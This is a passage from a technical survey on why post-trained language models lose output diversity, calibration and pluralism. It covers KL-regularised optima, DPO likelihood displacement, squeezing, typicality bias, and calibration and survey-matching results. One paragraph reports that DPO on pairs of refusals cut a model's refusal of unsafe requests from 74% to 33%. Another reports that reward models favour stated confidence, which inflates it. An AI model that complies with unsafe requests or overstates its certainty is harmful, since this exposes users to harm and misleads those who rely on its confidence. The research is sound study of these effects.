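When raters barely care about a choice, such as which of two synonyms to use, how far the optimum narrows it depends on $\beta$. A 51–49 preference becomes near-certainty at $\beta = 0.01$ but only 60–40 at $\beta = 0.1$. If raters are exactly indifferent, the two words keep their reference ratio whatever $\beta$ is. Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to such choices, but their claim that the optimum would pick one word nearly every time is too strong. The optimum narrows a response mainly in the respects that raters reward, which may be why wording can stay varied while the content of stories converges.

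Even with a KL penalty, training can make an answer so improbable that a user will almost never see it. Some researchers nevertheless regard the penalty as a guarantee against narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it offers little practical protection, because a probability of one in a million is still nonzero.

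### Controlling diversity separately

The KL penalty combines two incentives under one coefficient:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when responses are more varied, while the sum is higher when the reference model assigns them high probability. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move away from the reference therefore also weakens the incentive for variety. Removing the KL term would make the optimum narrower still, although Slocum and colleagues blame that term for lost diversity. They argue, more usefully, that the two incentives need separate coefficients.

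Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own weight $\alpha$ and keeps $\beta$ for the other part. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers RLHF and DPO. In the example, $\alpha=1$ restores the 60–40 split for any value of $\beta$. The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature on whole responses.

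Raising the ordinary temperature adds a small risk of a bad token at every step. If the risk is 1% per token, a 200-token response has an 87% chance of containing at least one bad token. Applying temperature to whole responses preserves their order of probability, so the best response stays the most likely. However, it also removes much of the reference model's preference for coherent text. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference model has only an eightfold disadvantage from the reference term. Slocum and colleagues found that a middle setting worked best. They suggest noisy ratings as one reason, since raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in their main dataset, and amplifying the majority can filter out random errors.

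Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SPL and with DPO, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a raised temperature in all nine combinations. It beat every sampling method they tried, including ones that cut off unlikely tokens, in six of the nine.

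Standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, but SPL did 10% better than DPO on the hardest GSM8K problems when each model had 128 attempts. On those problems, SPL matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. SPL also improved calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

SPL did less well in an outside test. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with RLHF and the paper's own methods on four models. SPL's outputs were usually more diverse than RLHF's, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they were the least diverse of any method's, and on both Llama models their quality fell below that of the starting model. Pan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results suggest that changing the optimum does not reliably change what training produces.

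### Small differences in reward and exact ties

The same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic check. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use it in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that common settings define a target distribution with nearly all its probability on one kind of response. If two responses are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the one with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

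A response with a higher reward can also overtake one that is more likely in the reference model, once $\beta$ falls below a threshold that one can calculate. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one response a reward of 1.0 and another, about seven times as likely in the reference model, a reward of 0.75. The formula predicts that the first response becomes more likely than the second when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. In the trained model, this switch happened between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

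When two responses have exactly the same reward, the exponential factors cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This is usually the case in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. Lowering $\beta$ therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

That argument explains why RLVR would fail to add variety among correct answers, but not why it would remove existing variety. GX-Chen and colleagues observed this loss in their simplest experiment, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one number, and most settled on 1, which the original model favoured. The optimum would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on one number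 overshot it.

Training can produce such an overshoot. In a plain softmax model, the expected reinforcement learning update to an answer's logit is proportional to $\pi(y)\,(R(y)-\bar{R})$, where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $R(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Suppose the model outputs "1" with probability 0.5, "2" with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer otherwise. If "1" and "2" each earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. The logit for "1" then rises in proportion to 0.10 and the logit for "2" in proportion to 0.06, so the more common answer gains probability relative to the other even though their rewards are equal.

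*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to maximising expected reward, a pressure that the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so that being common no longer gives an outcome an advantage.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead changed the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks one good response $z$ as an anchor and gives every response above a quality threshold the reward

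$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses become equally likely. In the experiment with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

The results on open-ended chat were weaker. The starting model gave an average of 4.01 functionally distinct responses. The average was 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard methods, and 4.14 or 4.62 after MARA, depending on the form of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 under every method, including MARA. Standard training barely reduced the number of distinct responses, so this was a weak test of whether MARA prevents collapse.

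### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$, as derived above. This divergence averages over the model's own responses. If the target has two equally likely modes and the model covers only one, the reverse KL divergence is just $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's responses, is infinite. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the loss of diversity in reasoning models to this mode-seeking behaviour.

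GX-Chen and colleagues object that a model covering only one mode of a target with several modes has not reached the minimum KL divergence, which is zero. A model flexible enough to represent the target would match it under either direction of the divergence. They argue that a narrow result usually means the target is narrow.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether real models can represent and reach their targets. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case where they cannot. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal result is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. If no setting of the model's parameters produces that distribution, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards the available distribution with the fewest errors, which may have very few different outputs. This prediction is qualitative,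 but it would explain a loss of variety among correct answers that the ideal result alone does not explain.

Many current recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without one. With $\beta = 0$ the formula no longer applies. Any mixture of the highest-reward responses is then optimal, so the starting model and the training process determine how varied the outputs are. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, so removing the penalty does not necessarily cause a large collapse.

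### How DPO moves probability elsewhere

DPO is guaranteed to reach the shared optimum only if its data compare enough responses to determine all their relative probabilities. A typical dataset has one pair of responses per prompt, so training can move probability from both to responses outside the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* as the preferred response becoming less likely while the loss improves. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability moved to "Yes". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on held-out test data.

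The geometry of the unembedding explains how an opposite answer can gain. For a preferred token $y^+$ and a rejected token $y^-$, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, the difference between their rows of the unembedding. This changes every other token's logit by an amount proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

"No" and "Never" have similar rows, so much of what they share cancels. The remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

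For longer responses, Razin and colleagues predict displacement from the hidden states themselves. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the final-layer hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score means the two texts in a pair are more similar and should cause more displacement. The researchers sorted a standard preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The order of the groups exactly matched the severity of displacement. Neither the number of edits between the texts nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the severity.

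Displacement can weaken the behavior that training is meant to strengthen. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and training on them cut the refusal rate from 74% to 33%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

Displacement alone does not imply less diversity, because the lost probability could spread over many other responses. The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explains why it tends to concentrate instead. To make a rejected token $y^-$ less likely, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

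$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left(p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y^-]\right)$$

The rejected token's logit falls, and each other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training rejects the last. After one large step with $\eta=1$, they have about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains ten percentage points, of which less than one comes from the rejected token and the rest from the two tokens that were not rejected. The effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely, which is often the case when another model wrote it.

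Ren and Sutherland measured how DPO changes the probability of different responses in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. All the responses they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred one. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the model's own most likely token at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63. That took eight passes through the data. Many DPO runs use only one, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

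The researchers reduced the squeezing by first using SFT to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary version when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was. *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from tokens to whole responses and to reinforcement learning, where penalising unlikely responses concentrates probability on the most likely one.

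### Narrow data and a taste for typical text

Similar training examples can also narrow a model's outputs. Developers often take SFT responses from only a few other models, as they did for the Olmo 3 line that lost most of its diversity during SFT. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one ChatGPT response made other ChatGPT responses more likely, even when their meanings differed. They suggest that the responses share recognizable stock phrases. Adding prompts may therefore add less variety than it appears to if the same model answers them all.

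*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked one open model's recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also cites work by Liu that traces the collapse in diversity to the preference-optimisation stage, with SFT preserving diversity and DPO reducing it. That finding does not show whether the preference data or the DPO method causes the loss.

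Preference data may favour similar responses even when the responses being compared vary. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and report finding this bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes the evidence as showing that annotators favour responses to which base models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias, because a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly reproduces it.

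The formula for the optimum shows how even a mild bias can matter. Suppose that the reward is a response's quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for typicality, $c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+c/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{q(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $c=\beta=0.1$, the exponent on the reference probability is 2, so two equally good responses that the reference model gives in a ratio of 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 4 to 1.

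Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, then draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Requesting a list helps because a typical list contains several different jokes, while the typical answer to a request for one joke is the most familiar one.

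Typicality bias cannot fully explain the narrowing, because models also narrow during SFT and RLVR, and neither involves people comparing responses. The explanation is most plausible for stories and opinions, where no correct answer dominates the reward.

### Which causes involve the hidden states?

The optimum of preference training is a distribution over responses, so it doesn't directly constrain hidden states. Typicality bias doesn't either, because it changes only the reward. To turn a 50–50 choice between tokens $a$ and $b$ into 98 to 2, a model needs a logit gap of about 4. It can create that gap by moving the hidden state along $W_a-W_b$, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, and the hidden states for other texts can remain as spread out as before.

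Squeezing comes from the softmax and can occur without any change in the hidden states. Ren and Sutherland show that it occurs in logistic regression, where the input vectors are fixed and only the weights that turn them into scores can change. The equivalent in a language model would be to train only the unembedding. In practice, training changes the hidden states too.

Of the causes discussed here, only likelihood displacement has a theory that directly involves hidden states. Razin and colleagues treat hidden states as freely trainable, and predict which direction they move and which preference pairs cause the most displacement. But their score measures how closely hidden states align, not how many dimensions they use. Different pairs push hidden states in different directions, so the combined effect could raise or lower effective rank. More than 99% of the inner products they computed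 for Llama-3-8B were positive. This suggests that most of the model's hidden states share a component, which would be different from a loss of dimensions.

Training on narrow data could make a model's hidden states more alike as it writes, simply because the text it writes is more alike. But representation collapse concerns hidden states on a fixed set of texts, and there is no clear reason why imitating a few teachers would make those states span fewer dimensions.

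Some evidence suggests that models retain alternatives they rarely produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on choices where every option should be equally likely. The models could describe this distribution but failed to sample from it. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and in some cases that option's logit was more than 14 higher than the alternative's, making it over a million times as likely at a temperature of 1.

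## Loss of calibration after preference training

A model may be right to put nearly all its probability on one answer, as when it is 99.9% sure that Paris is the capital of France. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Any system that passes uncertain answers to a human reviewer depends on calibration.

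### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into three bins.

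| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 45% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.14. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and slightly underconfident in the third, and both kinds of error increase the ECE.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns 25% to every option on a four-option test. Its ECE is zero, but its predictions don't help identify the right answer. ECE can also fall while confidence stays the same. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the ECE of a model that is always 100% confident falls from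 0.5 to 0.2 when its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. Post-training often changes accuracy, which makes ECE before and after training harder to compare.

### Three things called confidence

Most studies measure a model's confidence in a factual answer by the probability of the answer's tokens or by the share of sampled responses that agree. Others ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "very high". Stated confidence can differ from these other measures because the model generates it as text, like the rest of its response.

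*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* uses the term in a third sense, calling a model well calibrated if the spread of its answers matches the spread of preferences in a population. The paper also reports ordinary ECE on exam questions. ECE is undefined for contested questions such as how best to reduce inequality, because they have no correct answer to score against. A model could be perfectly calibrated on trivia and still give every user the same political opinion.

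Low output diversity can also accompany good calibration on questions of fact. A model that gives the same answer, "Paris", in all sixteen samples is well calibrated if Paris is correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found varied but underconfident answers in base models that reason step by step through school mathematics problems. They drew 50 responses per question, grouped them by final answer, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The most common answer was nearly always right, but its share was well below 100%. If the share were 60% and the answer right 98% of the time, the calibration error would be 0.38. Narrowing such a model's outputs towards its most common answer would improve its calibration.

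### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the RLHF version was much less so.

Recent open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and finished models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They ran each finished model twice, with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks each speaker's turn. The table gives the ECE.

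| Model | Base | Finished, no template | Finished, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Training accounts for an average of 0.13 of the rise, and the template adds about 0.03. Accuracy went up in every pair, but confidence went up more.

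Stated confidence also became less calibrated. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the finished ones. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that endorses every option it is shown scores poorly on this test. The finished models were also, on average, 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it came from a user, depending on how the researchers asked.

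Comparing these pairs cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT. The best evidence on that question comes from models with public checkpoints. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* also found DPO less calibrated than its SFT starting point, on MMLU and on a test of common misconceptions. Both studies used Mistral-7B models from the Zephyr family of training recipes, so their results are not fully independent.

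In Tülu 3, the loss of calibration starts earlier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the model on 22,267 trivia questions after each training stage and counted the answers with at least 95% confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The fourth column below shows the share of these confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers | Entropy of first token |
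|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.6 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.8 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.2 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.9 |

Answers given with at least 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. Only the base model meets that standard, and the model misses it after every later training stage. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but the number of confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled. The share of confident answers that are wrong is therefore a fairer measure, and by that measure SFT did about as much harm as DPO.

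The paper's wider comparison of five model families is less reliable because two of its tables conflict. Accuracy falls after post-training in one table and rises in the other, and the ECE levels also differ. Both tables, however, show ECE rising sharply in every family.

Huang and colleagues also report that narrower outputs make errors harder to catch. A common way to catch errors is to sample several answers and distrust the ones that vary in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones in base models, but only 0.51 in finished models. When the researchers sampled again, about two thirds of the confident errors repeated the same wrong name.

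### When supervised fine-tuning helps

In other experiments, SFT improved calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. SFT cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left models overconfident.

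The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues suggests how both results can be true. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the text that follows. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, it can lower that loss just by shifting some probability away from its most likely answers. Training should make such a simple correction, provided that the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. But the argument covers only questions like those in the training data. Xie and colleagues trained on the seven tasks they tested, whereas Tülu's SFT data are a general mixture, and imitating fluent answers to other questions puts little pressure on a model to lower its confidence about obscure trivia.

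### How preference training produces overconfidence

One cause is the reward model's bias toward stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added random confidence scores to pairs of identical responses, between 7 and 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when the response was bad. A language model trained with such a reward model gets more reward for claiming certainty, whether or not it knows the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, the models' stated confidence scores were spread out before RLHF or DPO and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

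The effect on ECE is less clear than the paper suggests. Its text describes worse calibration after PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, but its results for Llama3-8B show ECE falling in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98% before and nearly 100% after, so ECE fell because accuracy rose, not because the model became less confident.

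The sharpened optimum of RLHF and DPO affects token probabilities instead, even without a bias towards confident wording. Suppose that raters prefer one of two answers by 70 to 30, that the preferred answer is right 70% of the time, and that the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum gives the preferred answer 70%, which is perfectly calibrated. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives more than 99.9%, and the ECE is about 0.30. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency to favour one response carries over to multiple-choice questions that the preference data never covered.

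Real preference data can push the model further, because most pairs have a single label. With no recorded disagreement, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so the gap keeps growing until training ends. Huang and colleagues ran DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes through the data. ECE rose from 0.28 after the first pass to 0.41 after the last, and accuracy fell from 48% to 43%.

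### Restoring calibration

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which uses held-out questions to choose a temperature for the answer options. It lowers confidence without changing which answer the model ranks highest. Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in practice was a short round of SFT on 3,000 exam questions with the letters of their correct answers. They picked models with notably poor calibration, so the ECE values before repair are not typical. The table gives ECE for the three models they describe as DPO-trained, first on questions like those in the training set and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test left out of training.

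| Model | Similar questions: DPO | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: DPO | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning did better in every comparison except the new test for Tülu, where the two methods tied. Accuracy rose slightly, and the models kept most of their performance in comparisons of chat quality. Developers can therefore make an assistant helpful without making it overconfident, at least on multiple-choice questions.

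Developers can also change the training itself. Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When Llama3-8B answered the common-sense questions directly, this cut its ECE from 0.17 under ordinary PPO to 0.12. Adjusting the reward during PPO instead cut it to 0.05. Huang and colleagues capped the gap that DPO rewards. This held accuracy steady over ten passes, but ECE still rose, though more slowly, to 0.36.

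In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), penalizing misjudged confidence works well for calibration. If a model states confidence $c$ and is right with probability $p$, a penalty of $(c-1)^2$ for right answers and $c^2$ for wrong ones is smallest on average when $c = p$. A reward for correctness alone does not train the model to report $p$, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that this reward produced the most overconfident models of any tested. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.79 on questions that require combining several facts. Ordinary RLVR reduced it to 0.38, mostly by raising accuracy from 16% to 62%. Adding a calibration reward reduced it to 0.09 at almost the same accuracy.

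Most of these repairs target confidence, and calibrating it better does not necessarily restore variety in stories or opinions. Xiao and colleagues measured calibration, accuracy and chat quality but not diversity. The separate entropy weight in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* is an exception, as it increased diversity and also brought calibration error below that of the SFT model. One would expect this result if the sharpened optimum contributes to the loss of both calibration and diversity.

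### Calibration and hidden states

None of the studies discussed here measured calibration error and effective rank on the same checkpoints. Calibration error can change without a change in effective rank, as when temperature scaling alters a model's output probabilities but not its hidden states. The method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also recalibrates a trained model without altering its weights. Training could similarly make a model overconfident by enlarging all its logits in proportion, without reducing effective rank.

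Huang and colleagues came closest to studying confidence and hidden states together. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the hidden states of earlier layers, to see which token ranked highest at each layer. In confident wrong answers from Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two logits stayed near zero through the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4. Confident right answers followed the same pattern, in both the base and the fine-tuned model. Some late growth was bound to appear because the researchers had selected only answers that ended with high confidence. The result shows at which layers confidence forms, but not how many dimensions the hidden states use.

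In Tülu models, confident errors became more common after SFT and again after DPO. Li and colleagues found that effective rank rose in Tülu models during the same two stages. The two groups used different texts and measures, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that developers could have detected the loss of calibration from a fall in rank.

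## Loss of pluralism: which viewpoints a model can still express

Calibration makes sense only for questions with a right answer. When reasonable people disagree, as they do about whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, what matters is pluralism, a model's ability to represent the range of reasonable views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

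- Overton pluralism: a single response presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism: the response reflects a particular perspective when the prompt asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose that 60% of residents favour the car ban and 40% oppose it. The table describes four possible models.

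| Model | Behaviour | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Argues for the ban in 60% of samples and against it in 40%; argues either side on request | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Sets out both sides every time; argues either side on request | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Sets out both sides every time, even if the user wants only one | Yes | No | No |
| D | Argues for the ban every time; argues against it on request | No | Yes | No |

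Only model A's responses vary from sample to sample, so B, C and D would score similarly low on per-prompt diversity, although B keeps two kinds of pluralism and C and D keep one each. The steep fall in embedding distance on contested questions in the Olmo 3 models therefore does not show which kind of pluralism those models lost.

Each definition also requires someone to decide which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population the model should match. A poor choice of reasonable answers produces false balance, where the model presents a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

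### Matching a population

Sorensen and colleagues tested distributional pluralism with multiple-choice survey questions. They compared the human distribution of answers $p$ with the model's distribution $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each lies from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,m]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,m]}$$

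The table gives the average distance from answers in two countries, before and after post-training.

| Model | US: base | US: post-trained | Japan: base | Japan: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Post-training moved every model further from both countries, though only slightly for GPT-3, where the researchers were unsure they had the right base model. The two countries were 0.26 apart, closer to each other than any model was to either, even before post-training. SFT alone was enough to cause the drift. On the US questions, it increased the distance from 0.38 for the first LLaMA model to 0.41 for Alpaca and 0.52 for Tulu, both built from that model without preference training.

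Much of this drift may come from models becoming too certain rather than switching sides. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the majority answer to a 60–40 question has a distance of 0.40, compared with 0.52 for one that always gives the minority answer. Sorensen and colleagues also found lower entropy after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation.

Spread-out answers are not enough to simulate a population, however. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) separated variation within a person from variation between people. They asked simulated individuals twice which colour they associated with a word, and scored each word by

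$$d_w = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(s)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $S$ is the set of individuals, $\Delta E_{\text{internal}}$ is the perceptual distance between one individual's two colours, and $\Delta E_{\text{population}}$ is the distance between different individuals' colours. If everyone repeats their own colour exactly and different people's colours are 40 units apart, the score is about 28. If everyone draws at random from the same wide range, both distances are 40 and the score is 0, even though the answers are just as spread out.

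People scored 15.82 on this test, and no model scored close to that. The researchers tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one in each pair with preference training and one without. They simulated individuals by raising the temperature or by adding text to the prompt, such as a description of a person. The preference-trained models generally scored lower than their partners, both on this test and on a second one that estimated whether a simulated population held more than one concept of an animal or a politician. Unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased diversity more than descriptions of people did, which suggests that the models were reacting more to noise than to the person described.

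This was early evidence of a loss beyond wording, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. Some paired models shared only a base model, so their SFT data differed too. The paper's terms "conceptual representations" and "internal diversity" can mislead, because the researchers inferred both from the models' answers and never examined hidden states.

### Variety inside a single answer

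Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that alignment keeps the variety of views in a model's output but changes where it appears. A base model gives one view per sample, so a reader needs several samples to see the range. An aligned model covers the range in one long answer and gives that same answer each time.

The base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B answered 434 contested yes-or-no questions, with five samples per question. The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's and more alike. The average share of word stems that two answers had in common was 0.36 for the chat model and 0.17 for the base model. Length alone does not explain the similarity, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were a quarter as long as the chat model's and even more alike, at 0.45.

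GPT-4 then labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model gave many more "both" answers and was more consistent across samples. In the car ban example, training had turned a model like A into one more like B or C.

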